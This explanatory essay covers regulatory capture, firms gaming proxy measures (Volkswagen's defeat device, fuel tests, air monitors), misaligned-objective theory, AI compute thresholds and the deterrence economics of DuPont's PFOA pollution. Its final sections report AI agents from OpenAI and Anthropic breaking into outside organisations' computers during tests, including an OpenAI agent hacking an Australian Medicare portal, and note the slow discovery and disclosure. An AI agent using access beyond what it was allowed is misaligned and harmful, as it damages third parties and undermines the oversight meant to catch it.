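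The figures in Ansolabehere's study also predate super PACs, which since 2010 have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. A company that can threaten to spend millions against a legislator has more leverage than one that can give $10,000.

### Former staff and future employers

Companies often hire lobbyists who used to work in government, either for what they know or for whom they know. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist still understands Congress but has lost a contact. The economists found that the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24 percent and that the drop lasted. It was larger when the senator had been more senior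 or had sat on more powerful committees. Clients were evidently paying partly for access to the senator. The study measured what clients paid, not what Congress did, so it doesn't show whether they got better laws in return.

Officials may also favour firms that could hire them later. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann tested this in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners each decide many applications and often later join law firms that represent applicants. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that eventually hired them than to other firms. They were also more lenient toward firms they might have wanted to join but didn't, so firms hiring examiners who already liked their work doesn't fully explain the pattern. Later inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners approved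 weaker applications.

The prospect of a private job can also make an official tougher. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They measured toughness by how much of the investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal charges followed, and whether the case named the chief executive. On the whole, lawyers who left for private firms had enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill.

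The two results are compatible if officials do what future employers will reward. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who has won difficult cases, and a court case displays a lawyer's ability publicly. A patent examiner's approvals are routine, and hardly anyone but the applicant notices a generous one. Nobody has tested this explanation across many agencies, and the two studies use different methods, so it would be unwise to assume that the revolving door always weakens or always strengthens enforcement.

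### Comments on proposed rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compares the drafts and final versions of more than 30 federal rules, and uses almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 to check who asked for the changes. Agencies tended to change rules the way business commenters wanted, but not the way other commenters wanted. The effect was stronger where businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

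Recent studies make it harder to tell how much comments influence rules. Love (2026) tracked changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the text. According to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because they want a record that will stand up in court. These findings weaken any study that treats a citation as a sign of influence. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) found that the SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to other members of Congress, and that it responded more to better comments. But Kinnard measured responsiveness by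 citations, so the SEC may have answered the better comments more carefully without changing its rules because of them.

Even a change that a commenter wanted may have another cause. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, broke 36 rulemakings at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into single obligations, such as one deadline or one emission threshold, and used a language model to match 70,075 comments to them. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the rest. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, however, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Most of the revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. The EPA was also about as likely to revise an obligation that a commenter supported as one that a commenter opposed.

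So agencies change a lot of text for their own reasons, or for reasons that don't appear in the comments. But more than half of all comments to the EPA exist only as attachments, a form that many organisations use, and Fan and Yao included only a small sample of them. The missing attachments could easily include an industry's most detailed arguments.

Many of the changes agencies make are minor. On rules with large economic effects, agencies changed something on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised, according to *When Will They Listen?*, a study from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests to change the policy. Clarifications can still be worth a lot of money if they settle whether a rule covers a particular plant or product.

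*The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a study of a random sample of 182 rulemakings, found that community groups from heavily polluted areas and tribal governments were among the least likely to get what they asked for. Like the Yackees' work, this suggests that influence is unequal, but it doesn't show whether agencies favour certain groups or just respond to the legal and technical arguments that those groups can afford to make.

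Comparisons of drafts and final rules also miss proposals that never became final. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how the Department of Energy abandoned its 2023 proposal for stove efficiency standards after "a veritable avalanche of adverse comments" from industry groups. The department issued weaker standards in early 2024 through a direct final rule, which an agency can publish without first taking comments on a draft. A study that matched drafts with their final versions could therefore miss how far the department had retreated. The industry's comments may not have been decisive, since gas stoves were by then a national political issue.

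### Information capture and cultural capture

A firm can also overwhelm an agency with material. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this information capture in a 2010 article. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, and a court may strike down its rule if it ignores an important one. A firm faces no penalty for length or obscurity, so it can send thousands of pages of technical objections, all of which the agency's staff must read and answer. Consumer and environmental groups drop out if they can't afford experts to follow the argument, and the agency ends up dealing mainly with the industry. This can happen even if everything the firm submits is true. Wagner's account differs from the Laffont–Tirole model, in which an industry gains when officials hide what they know.

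Wagner, Barnes and Peters looked for signs of this in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). Industry groups submitted 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent. Before the EPA published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Such an imbalance is one of the conditions for information capture, but the figures don't show how often the volume of material, rather than its quality, changed an official's decision. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, former EPA officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, so some of what industry sends is probably useful. Counting the citations in comments, as Tran and her colleagues did for AI policy, doesn't settle the question either, because a long comment can be hard to use without citing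 anything.

In a 2014 chapter about the financial crisis, James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. By his account, officials are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circle. A bank supervisor who studied with bankers, admires them and meets them often may believe that a stricter rule would be foolish, without expecting any reward for thinking so.

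Cultural capture is very hard to tell apart from ordinary persuasion. An official who agrees with bankers after years of talking to them may have been captured or may have learned something. Researchers can't tell which from the decision, and they can't randomly assign officials different friends. In one of the few direct attempts to measure cultural capture, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed Dutch financial supervisors and found that those who identified more with the financial sector did worse at their work. That fits Kwak's account, but a survey in one country can't establish how much cultural capture has changed the rules.

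### Influence that leaves no record

Firms choose where to lobby, which can make lobbying look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose firms support 100 bills that each have a 60 percent chance of passing without their help, and ignore 100 others that each have a 10 percent chance. If the lobbying does nothing, about 60 of the first group and 10 of the second will pass, so lobbying will seem to work very well. Suppose instead that firms oppose the 100 likelier bills and cut their chances to 50 percent. About 50 will pass, compared with 10 of the ignored bills, and a careless researcher could conclude that industry opposition helps a bill. The usual remedy is to find something that changes how much firms lobby but has no other effect on the bill. Such things are hard to find, so Kang relied on a model instead.

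A threat can influence policy without leaving anything for researchers to measure. If a legislator expects an industry to fund an opponent, or a governor expects a company to close a plant, the proposal may never appear, and the firm spends nothing. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Kang (2015) wrote that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups in Washington might keep some policies off the agenda of Congress. The energy study couldn't detect this because it began with policies already introduced. Baumgartner's team couldn't detect it either, because they started with issues on which lobbyists were already active.

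Firms also combine methods. Donations may secure a meeting, a former aide may run it, and the company's engineers may supply the argument. *The Market for Political Influence*, a paper on how these methods fit together, criticizes earlier work for examining each one separately. A study of donations alone could find almost no effect even if donations were a necessary part of a successful lobbying campaign.

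With those gaps in mind, the evidence fits weak capture better than strong capture. The typical lobbying effort or donation changes a decision only slightly, and many have no detectable effect. But a small change in the odds can repay a firm with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, and small effects on many rules can add up. Influence seems greatest when a firm is defending the status quo, when it has few organised opponents, and when an official can do it a favour that hardly anyone else will notice. Voters' attention doesn't always prevent such influence. The Waxman–Markey bill was in the news for months, and its opponents still seem to have cut its chances appreciably.

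Some of this influence may become harder to measure. The Trump administration issued about 600 final rules at six science agencies in its first six months and skipped public comment for 182 of them, according to *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025), a report from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Any firms that helped shape those 182 rules would have done so through meetings and phone calls, which leave researchers much less to study than public comments do.

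## How do firms meet the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose?

A firm that can't get a rule changed can sometimes comply with it on paper and carry on much as before, because a rule has to specify something an inspector can check. Legislators may want clean air in cities, but nobody can trace a city's air back to particular cars, so regulators measure one car's exhaust emissions during a short test. The test result is a proxy measure, a quantity that rule-makers use in place of the outcome they want.

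A carmaker can improve its emissions test result by cleaning the exhaust all the time or only during the test. If the second is cheaper and detection is unlikely, a firm that cares only about profit will choose it, and regulators will then learn very little about the air from the result. Economists call this Goodhart's Law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed in monetary policy that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

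### Volkswagen's defeat device

Carmakers test new models on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that the main American test lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 11.04 miles and follows a published sequence of speeds. Because the sequence is published, any laboratory can repeat the test fairly, but carmakers also know exactly what a test looks like.

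Volkswagen's engineers realised in about 2006 that their new diesel engine couldn't satisfy both customers and the stricter American limits. Feeding exhaust gas back into a diesel engine cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which the car has to catch in a filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. The company got round the problem in these steps:

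1. Bosch supplied the computer that controlled the engine, along with its software. Contag and his colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch also wrote the code for the defeat device. Carmakers switched the code on by entering their own settings, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*.
2. During each trip, the software compared quantities such as time and distance travelled with those of a standard test.
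3. As long as they matched, the emission controls ran in full and the car met the limit.
4. When they stopped matching, the software cut back some of the controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.
5. American rules required carmakers to list and justify every device that altered the emission controls, as ICCT (2016), a briefing from a clean-transport research group, explains. Volkswagen left this one off the list.

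Laboratory tests could not expose the device because it made the cars comply during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the same research group, found the high emissions in 2014 by measuring cars in use. The EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. By then it had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

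Volkswagen met the numerical limit in the laboratory but still broke the law, because a separate American rule banned any device that made emission controls less effective in normal driving, with a few exceptions such as starting the engine. A car can also meet the limit in the laboratory and exceed it on the road without such a device. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving, and about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Those results don't show how many manufacturers had cheated, since an engine can run cleanest at the speeds and temperatures used in the test.

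### Fuel tests and air monitors

Carmakers have also improved their fuel ratings without hidden software. In 2007 the European Union announced its first binding limit on new cars' average carbon emissions, calculated from fuel consumption in a laboratory test. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official ratings with 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for cars released in 2006 to less than 4 for those released in 2014. Real consumption fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 releases to 5.9 for 2014 releases. The gap between real and official consumption grew from about 12 percent of the official figure for the oldest cars in the data to almost 55 percent for the newest. The economists concluded that about 65 percent of the improvement measured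 since the policy began was false.

The carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the tests, and the rules didn't explicitly forbid modifying the test cars. According to press and industry accounts, carmakers removed side mirrors and optional equipment, taped over seams and over-inflated tyres. Reynaert and Sallee inferred gaming from the gap and did not observe these tricks themselves. The gap grew at every large carmaker, and it still grew by 34 to 41 percentage points after Reynaert and Sallee allowed for changes in the mix of models, driving conditions and the age of the cars. But the policy affected all the carmakers at once, so the evidence that it caused the gaming is mainly the timing.

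Car buyers probably gained from the gaming on balance, even though it misled them about fuel costs. Honest compliance would have raised prices or pushed buyers into cars they liked less, and in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations this mattered much more than the misleading ratings. The losses fell on people harmed by the extra carbon. Reynaert and Sallee valued that harm at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, but it was spread too thinly for most of the victims to notice.

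Governments respond to proxy measures in the same way. The EPA uses ground monitors to judge whether an American county meets the limits on particulate pollution. Many of these monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule that the agency publishes a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored days with the days between them. Particulate pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The difference was more than 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had been close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. Zou found no such pattern around monitors that ran every day, or after a one-in-six-day monitor had closed.

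A 7 percent difference, if it held all year, could let a county pass when it should fail. A county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would record about 14.6 and meet the limit of 15 that applied at the time. Local governments, which face penalties if the county fails, may be part of the reason for the difference. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10 percent more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less. The difference came from cleaner air on monitored days, not from polluters moving their emissions to other days, so the monitoring did some good, but much less than it appeared from the readings.

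### Why rules leave gaps

A better test would have prevented much of this, but no rule can cover everything. Economists and legal scholars have long studied the same problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that the people who write a contract can't foresee every situation and may find it too expensive to write terms for the ones they do foresee. Other terms would be useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept them. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not mention hurricanes or rotten peas, though both parties would probably agree about what should happen in either case.

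Sometimes one party to a contract knows about a gap in it and keeps quiet because it expects to benefit. A carmaker that knows how to beat a test has the same reason not to tell the regulator. Courts and custom fill many gaps in contracts by supplying terms the parties never wrote down. They help less when a regulation sets a precise number, because a firm that meets the number can claim it has done what the law required.

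Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved how bad such omissions can be in theory. They had AI systems in mind, but their model applies to anyone who pursues an incomplete objective. It assumes that:

- People value several things and always prefer more of each.
- Limited resources force trade-offs, so it is impossible to increase everything for ever.
- The objective counts only some of the things people value.
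- The agent pursues this objective as far as it can and cares about nothing else.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, everything left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted thing were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which this pushes people's welfare below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted thing must be able to get bad enough.

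Their example has four things of value. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of the amounts can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the objective counts only the first two, that no amount can fall below zero, and that the agent starts with 1 unit of each counted thing and 7 of each omitted thing:

| Stage | Each counted thing | Each omitted thing | Agent's score | Total value |
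|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting value | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises at every stage, even after people start to become worse off, so someone who watched only the score would have no reason to stop.

Some of these assumptions fit a regulated firm well. No rule measures everything that people value, and firms do face trade-offs, as Volkswagen did between nitrogen oxide emissions and the life of its filter. But a firm's objective is profit rather than a high score on the rule's measure, and once it is safely under a limit, it usually has little reason to go further. It also gains nothing by reducing things that cost it nothing to provide. Customers, other laws, employees' consciences and the fear of scandal protect much of what a given rule omits. In the Dutch data, real fuel consumption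 improved a little, whereas in the theorem's worst case it would have got worse. The theorem is therefore better at predicting which way a determined firm will push than how far it will get.

### Training compute as a proxy for danger

The laws on frontier AI rely on a proxy too. Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, but this is hard to measure and often unknown until training ends. So they use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train the model. A developer can estimate this in advance, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

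The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model poses no such risk. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in a law passed that September. The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

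Compute can become a poor measure of capability even if no developer is trying to evade the law. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for the post-training that follows. From around September 2024, new post-training methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

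On that rough estimate, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of post-training would now need about 2.2 × 10^25 in total. With no loss of ability, it would drop from well above California's threshold to well below it, but it would still be above the European one. Epoch AI compared GPT-5 only with GPT-4.5, so its finding doesn't show that GPT-5 fell outside either law.

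Epoch AI attributed OpenAI's choice to the better returns from post-training and to pressure from competitors. GPT-5 came out before California passed its law. But a developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could use the same methods.

The result also depends on what a regulator counts. Epoch AI's comparison covered only the final training run. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments were included. Developers can also use a large model to write training material for a small one, so a regulator has to decide whether the compute used to train the large model should count toward the small model's total. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute again, so the drift may partly reverse. A threshold that works for one generation of models could still miss dangerous ones in the next, or catch harmless ones as computing gets cheaper.

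### Closing the gaps

Regulators can fix some proxies by measuring more. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six, so Zou estimated that intermittent monitoring saves only about $12 million a year nationwide. *Informed Enforcement*, a study in an economics journal, found that when China introduced real-time air monitors, officials took more action against local polluters and pollution fell. Reynaert has called for more realistic, randomised car tests enforced by third parties, according to the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases.

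Another remedy is to add a broad standard to the number. The ban on defeat devices covered any device that weakened emission controls in normal driving, so it applied to Volkswagen's software whether or not anyone had foreseen it. Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose systemic risk. A supervisor with this discretion can consider what a firm is actually doing, as bank examiners do.

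Legislators can also let officials update the number. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that regular updates can keep an incomplete objective useful if the agent doesn't change the world too quickly between updates or interfere with them. Regulation often meets neither condition. The European Union began replacing its fuel test only in 2017, ten years after announcing the carbon limit, and regulated firms routinely lobby over updates.

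Discretion also makes the law less predictable, which hurts firms that are trying to comply. And it gives firms a new way to influence how the law is applied. A firm can try to persuade an official, often in private, that its product is safe or that an exception applies, whereas it can't negotiate a fixed number once the rule is set. If the Commission considers designating a model below the threshold, the developer will have a strong reason to object, and the Commission may have to rely on the developer for much of the evidence.

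## When does breaking a rule pay?

Volkswagen's defeat device was illegal, so the company was also betting that nobody would catch it or that the penalty would be worth paying. The economist Gary Becker worked out when such a bet pays in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that an offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Delay matters too, because a company can earn a return on money that it won't have to pay for years. A firm that cares only about profit will therefore break a rule when

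G > p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t

where G is the gain today, p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty, r is the yearly return the firm can earn on its money, and t is the number of years until it pays.

Suppose a violation brings in $100 million today and carries a 50 percent chance of a $1 billion penalty in 20 years. The expected penalty is $500 million, but discounted at 10 percent a year it is worth only about $74 million today, so the violation pays. If the penalty came at once, the firm would expect a net loss of $400 million. To deter the violation despite the 20-year delay, a government would have to raise the penalty above $1.35 billion or the chance of punishment above 67 percent.

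Customers and investors may also punish a firm, and F can include the resulting losses. The condition leaves out conscience, and many managers obey rules even when breaking them would be profitable.

### Harm larger than the firm

A company can't pay more than it is worth, and limited liability means its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose a company worth $2 billion can save $50 million by skipping a precaution, but doing so creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, four times the saving. But the owners would lose at most $2 billion, an expected loss of $20 million, so they gain by skipping the precaution. A larger fine for the accident wouldn't deter them, because the accident would bankrupt the company anyway.

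The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It gives governments a reason to regulate dangerous activities in advance, or to require insurance, instead of relying on penalties afterwards.

### What DuPont knew

Breaking a rule or harming the public can also pay for a rich and respected company that could easily afford the penalty. From 1951 to 2013 DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. By 2003 its Washington Works plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the surrounding air, land and water. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), used thousands of internal documents, which had come out in lawsuits, to reconstruct what the company knew:

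- In the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits.
- By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that PFOA did not break down in the environment and built up in the body.
- In 1981, its supplier, 3M, reported that the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers, and two had defects in their eyes and nostrils. It moved female workers out of the unit but did not warn the authorities or the people living nearby.
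- In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains in the area and found PFOA in it.

DuPont executives met in May 1984 to decide whether to give up PFOA, burn the waste in an incinerator, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they worried about losing a very profitable business. They carried on without the incinerator, and the company later more than doubled production.

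The documents don't show that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. The meeting memo recorded a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure was not a health hazard, but left out key findings. Managers were unsure how much harm PFOA did, and they repeatedly chose not to pay for research that would have let them find out.

### The price of an incinerator

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales valued the total cost at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimated the health damage from PFOA at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 most exposed people and no environmental damage. With an incinerator, DuPont could have prevented much of the health damage and still kept its Teflon profits, which they valued at about $1.1 billion.

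DuPont eventually paid far more than an incinerator would have cost:

| Year | Reason for payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $200,000 |
| 2005 | Class action over drinking water | $107 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | About $350 million |
| 2005 | Failure to give the EPA information | $16.5 million |
| 2017 | About 3,500 personal lawsuits | $670 million |

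These payments total more than $1.1 billion, but because they came so late, they were worth only about $100 million in 1984. A company that cared only about its shareholders would therefore have bought the incinerator only if it thought the chance of punishment was above 19 percent.

Nobody knows how likely DuPont's managers thought they were to be caught. Shapira and Zingales argued that the managers probably put the chance below 19 percent, since chemical companies rarely reported risks and the EPA could do little to monitor them. When the agency offered a limited amnesty in 1991, companies filed 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

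They also listed four strokes of bad luck for DuPont. The plaintiffs found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails because they didn't realise a court could make the company hand them over. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the plaintiffs spent their settlement money on a large health study, which linked PFOA to six diseases. If each event had an independent 50 percent chance, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time.

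That argument is weaker than it looks, because the chance of some serious penalty was higher than the chance of this particular sequence of events. Almost any sequence seems unlikely when someone lists every step, and DuPont might have been caught in some other way. The emails and the health study also did more to increase the penalty than to expose the pollution.

The 19 percent threshold is probably too high as well. The $18.8 million estimate matches the cost of running the incinerator forever. If DuPont had run it only until 2013, when it stopped using PFOA, the cost would have been about $15 million and the threshold about 15 percent. The calculation also leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation, which would lower the threshold further. Most important, managers in 1984 couldn't have known that the large bills would take 21 to 33 years to arrive. If they had expected to pay the same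 total after ten years, its present value would have been about $450 million, and the incinerator would have been a good investment if the chance of punishment was above about 4 percent.

Shapira and Zingales claimed only that the pollution paid, and it may still have, but a single threshold makes the margin look much more certain than it is. They also chose the case to show how deterrence can fail, not to estimate how often it does.

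### Why nothing stopped it

Lawsuits, regulators and the fear of a bad reputation should back each other up. If each fails half the time for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together only one time in eight. But if all three depend on information that the company controls, they can fail together half the time. DuPont's case was closer to the second situation, because hardly anyone outside the industry knew that PFOA existed.

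People can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. DuPont numbered the copies of a 1994 memo on PFOA's effects so that it could collect and shred them, and one of its lawyers ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study PFOA, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The first lawsuit came from the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. They didn't know which chemical was responsible. Their lawyer, Bilott, identified it after 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA, which 3M did only because one of its employees had gone to the regulator.

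Regulators depended on DuPont for the same information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped shape, presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. The EPA couldn't restrict one without evidence of a substantial risk, and the company making or using it usually held that evidence. DuPont reported PFOA under several names. After finding PFOA in local water above its own guideline of 1 part per billion, DuPont raised the guideline to 150. It also hired two former senior EPA officials to deal with regulators. The state official who signed DuPont's first agreement over PFOA later joined the consulting firm DuPont had hired to carry it out.

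Bad publicity came too late to hurt the people responsible. Shapira and Zingales found that 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired by 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention. Reporters did not connect the other ten with PFOA. Local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising, and neighbours shunned the Tennants for threatening the area's largest employer. In 2003 a public relations firm offered to recruit leading scientists for DuPont, partly so that they could not advise the plaintiffs. In 2015, shortly before DuPont lost the first of the personal lawsuits, it moved the business that had used PFOA into a separate company, Chemours, and began referring reporters there.

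### Making violations cost more

Shapira and Zingales doubted that larger penalties alone would do much to deter violations. A company that faces a larger penalty has more reason to hide the evidence. Juries tend to consider how rich a defendant is, but seldom how likely it was to escape punishment. A company can also pay large dividends before the claims arrive, which leaves less for its victims.

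"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" favors making it harder for companies to keep secrets. It proposes rewarding people who expose pollution, much as the False Claims Act lets whistleblowers keep 15 percent of what the company pays. On a $670 million settlement, that share would have been about $100 million. Scores of people at DuPont knew about PFOA's effects, and one later admitted that he had kept quiet to protect the salary that supported his family. The paper also proposes that courts hold directors responsible for failing to monitor their company's most serious risks, and count missing records against them.

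They also proposed changing the rules on interest so that delay no longer makes a penalty cheaper. If the $1 billion penalty in the earlier example grew by 10 percent a year, the firm would owe $6.7 billion after 20 years, and the expected cost today would be the full $500 million. This works only if the firm still has $6.7 billion to pay.

### Fines for AI developers

The maximum penalties under the new AI laws vary widely. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

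For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, while the Californian maximum would be less than half an hour's revenue. Even for a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, the Californian maximum would be about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Comparing the maximum fine with the revenue that AI developers announce can mislead, because the companies often give a run rate, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. These figures are unaudited, and for a fast-growing company they are higher than actual sales over the past year. The Commission would base the maximum fine on the previous financial year, so it will lag behind a growing company's income.

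Suppose the developer with $20 billion in sales could make an extra $50 million in profit by skipping a required safety step and releasing a model early. In California, a single violation would be profitable even if the fine were certain. In Europe, it would be profitable only if the chance of the maximum fine were below about 8 percent, and the Commission can also demand that a company withdraw a model, which could cost far more. But California's law mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Where compliance is cheap, even a small fine and bad publicity may be enough to deter violations.

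The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Its first cases may concern OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because both companies' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during tests. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, but its spokesperson would confirm only that it had asked for information. The AI Act exempts some research, so the companies may argue that it doesn't cover what happened. The Commission had not penalised either company by early December, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026), from the French technology site KultureGeek.

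American authorities are relying on older laws. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) but had announced no findings or charges by early December. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI under consumer law (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk. Such suits could cost a developer far more than $1 million if the states win.

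### Who would find out

A fine of any size deters only if somebody discovers the violation. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent that it was testing internally to research medical spending. The agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in the Australian parliament to trace what followed:

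1. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time.
2. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs.
3. On 10 September the company emailed an address where the public can report security problems. It wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.
4. Government staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
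5. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

So OpenAI took almost two months to find the breach and another month to report it, and the government might never have found out on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and should have told the people affected much sooner.

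DuPont knew about its pollution and hid it for decades, whereas OpenAI disclosed a breach that the government had missed. Companies could decide for themselves at the time whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and the week before the hearing it said that it was spending over $500,000 a day on the search. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that it found the Australian breach only because it reviewed its records after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public. A developer that had not been through a public scandal might never have looked. Rewards for whistleblowers would not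 have helped either, since apparently nobody at the company knew until August.

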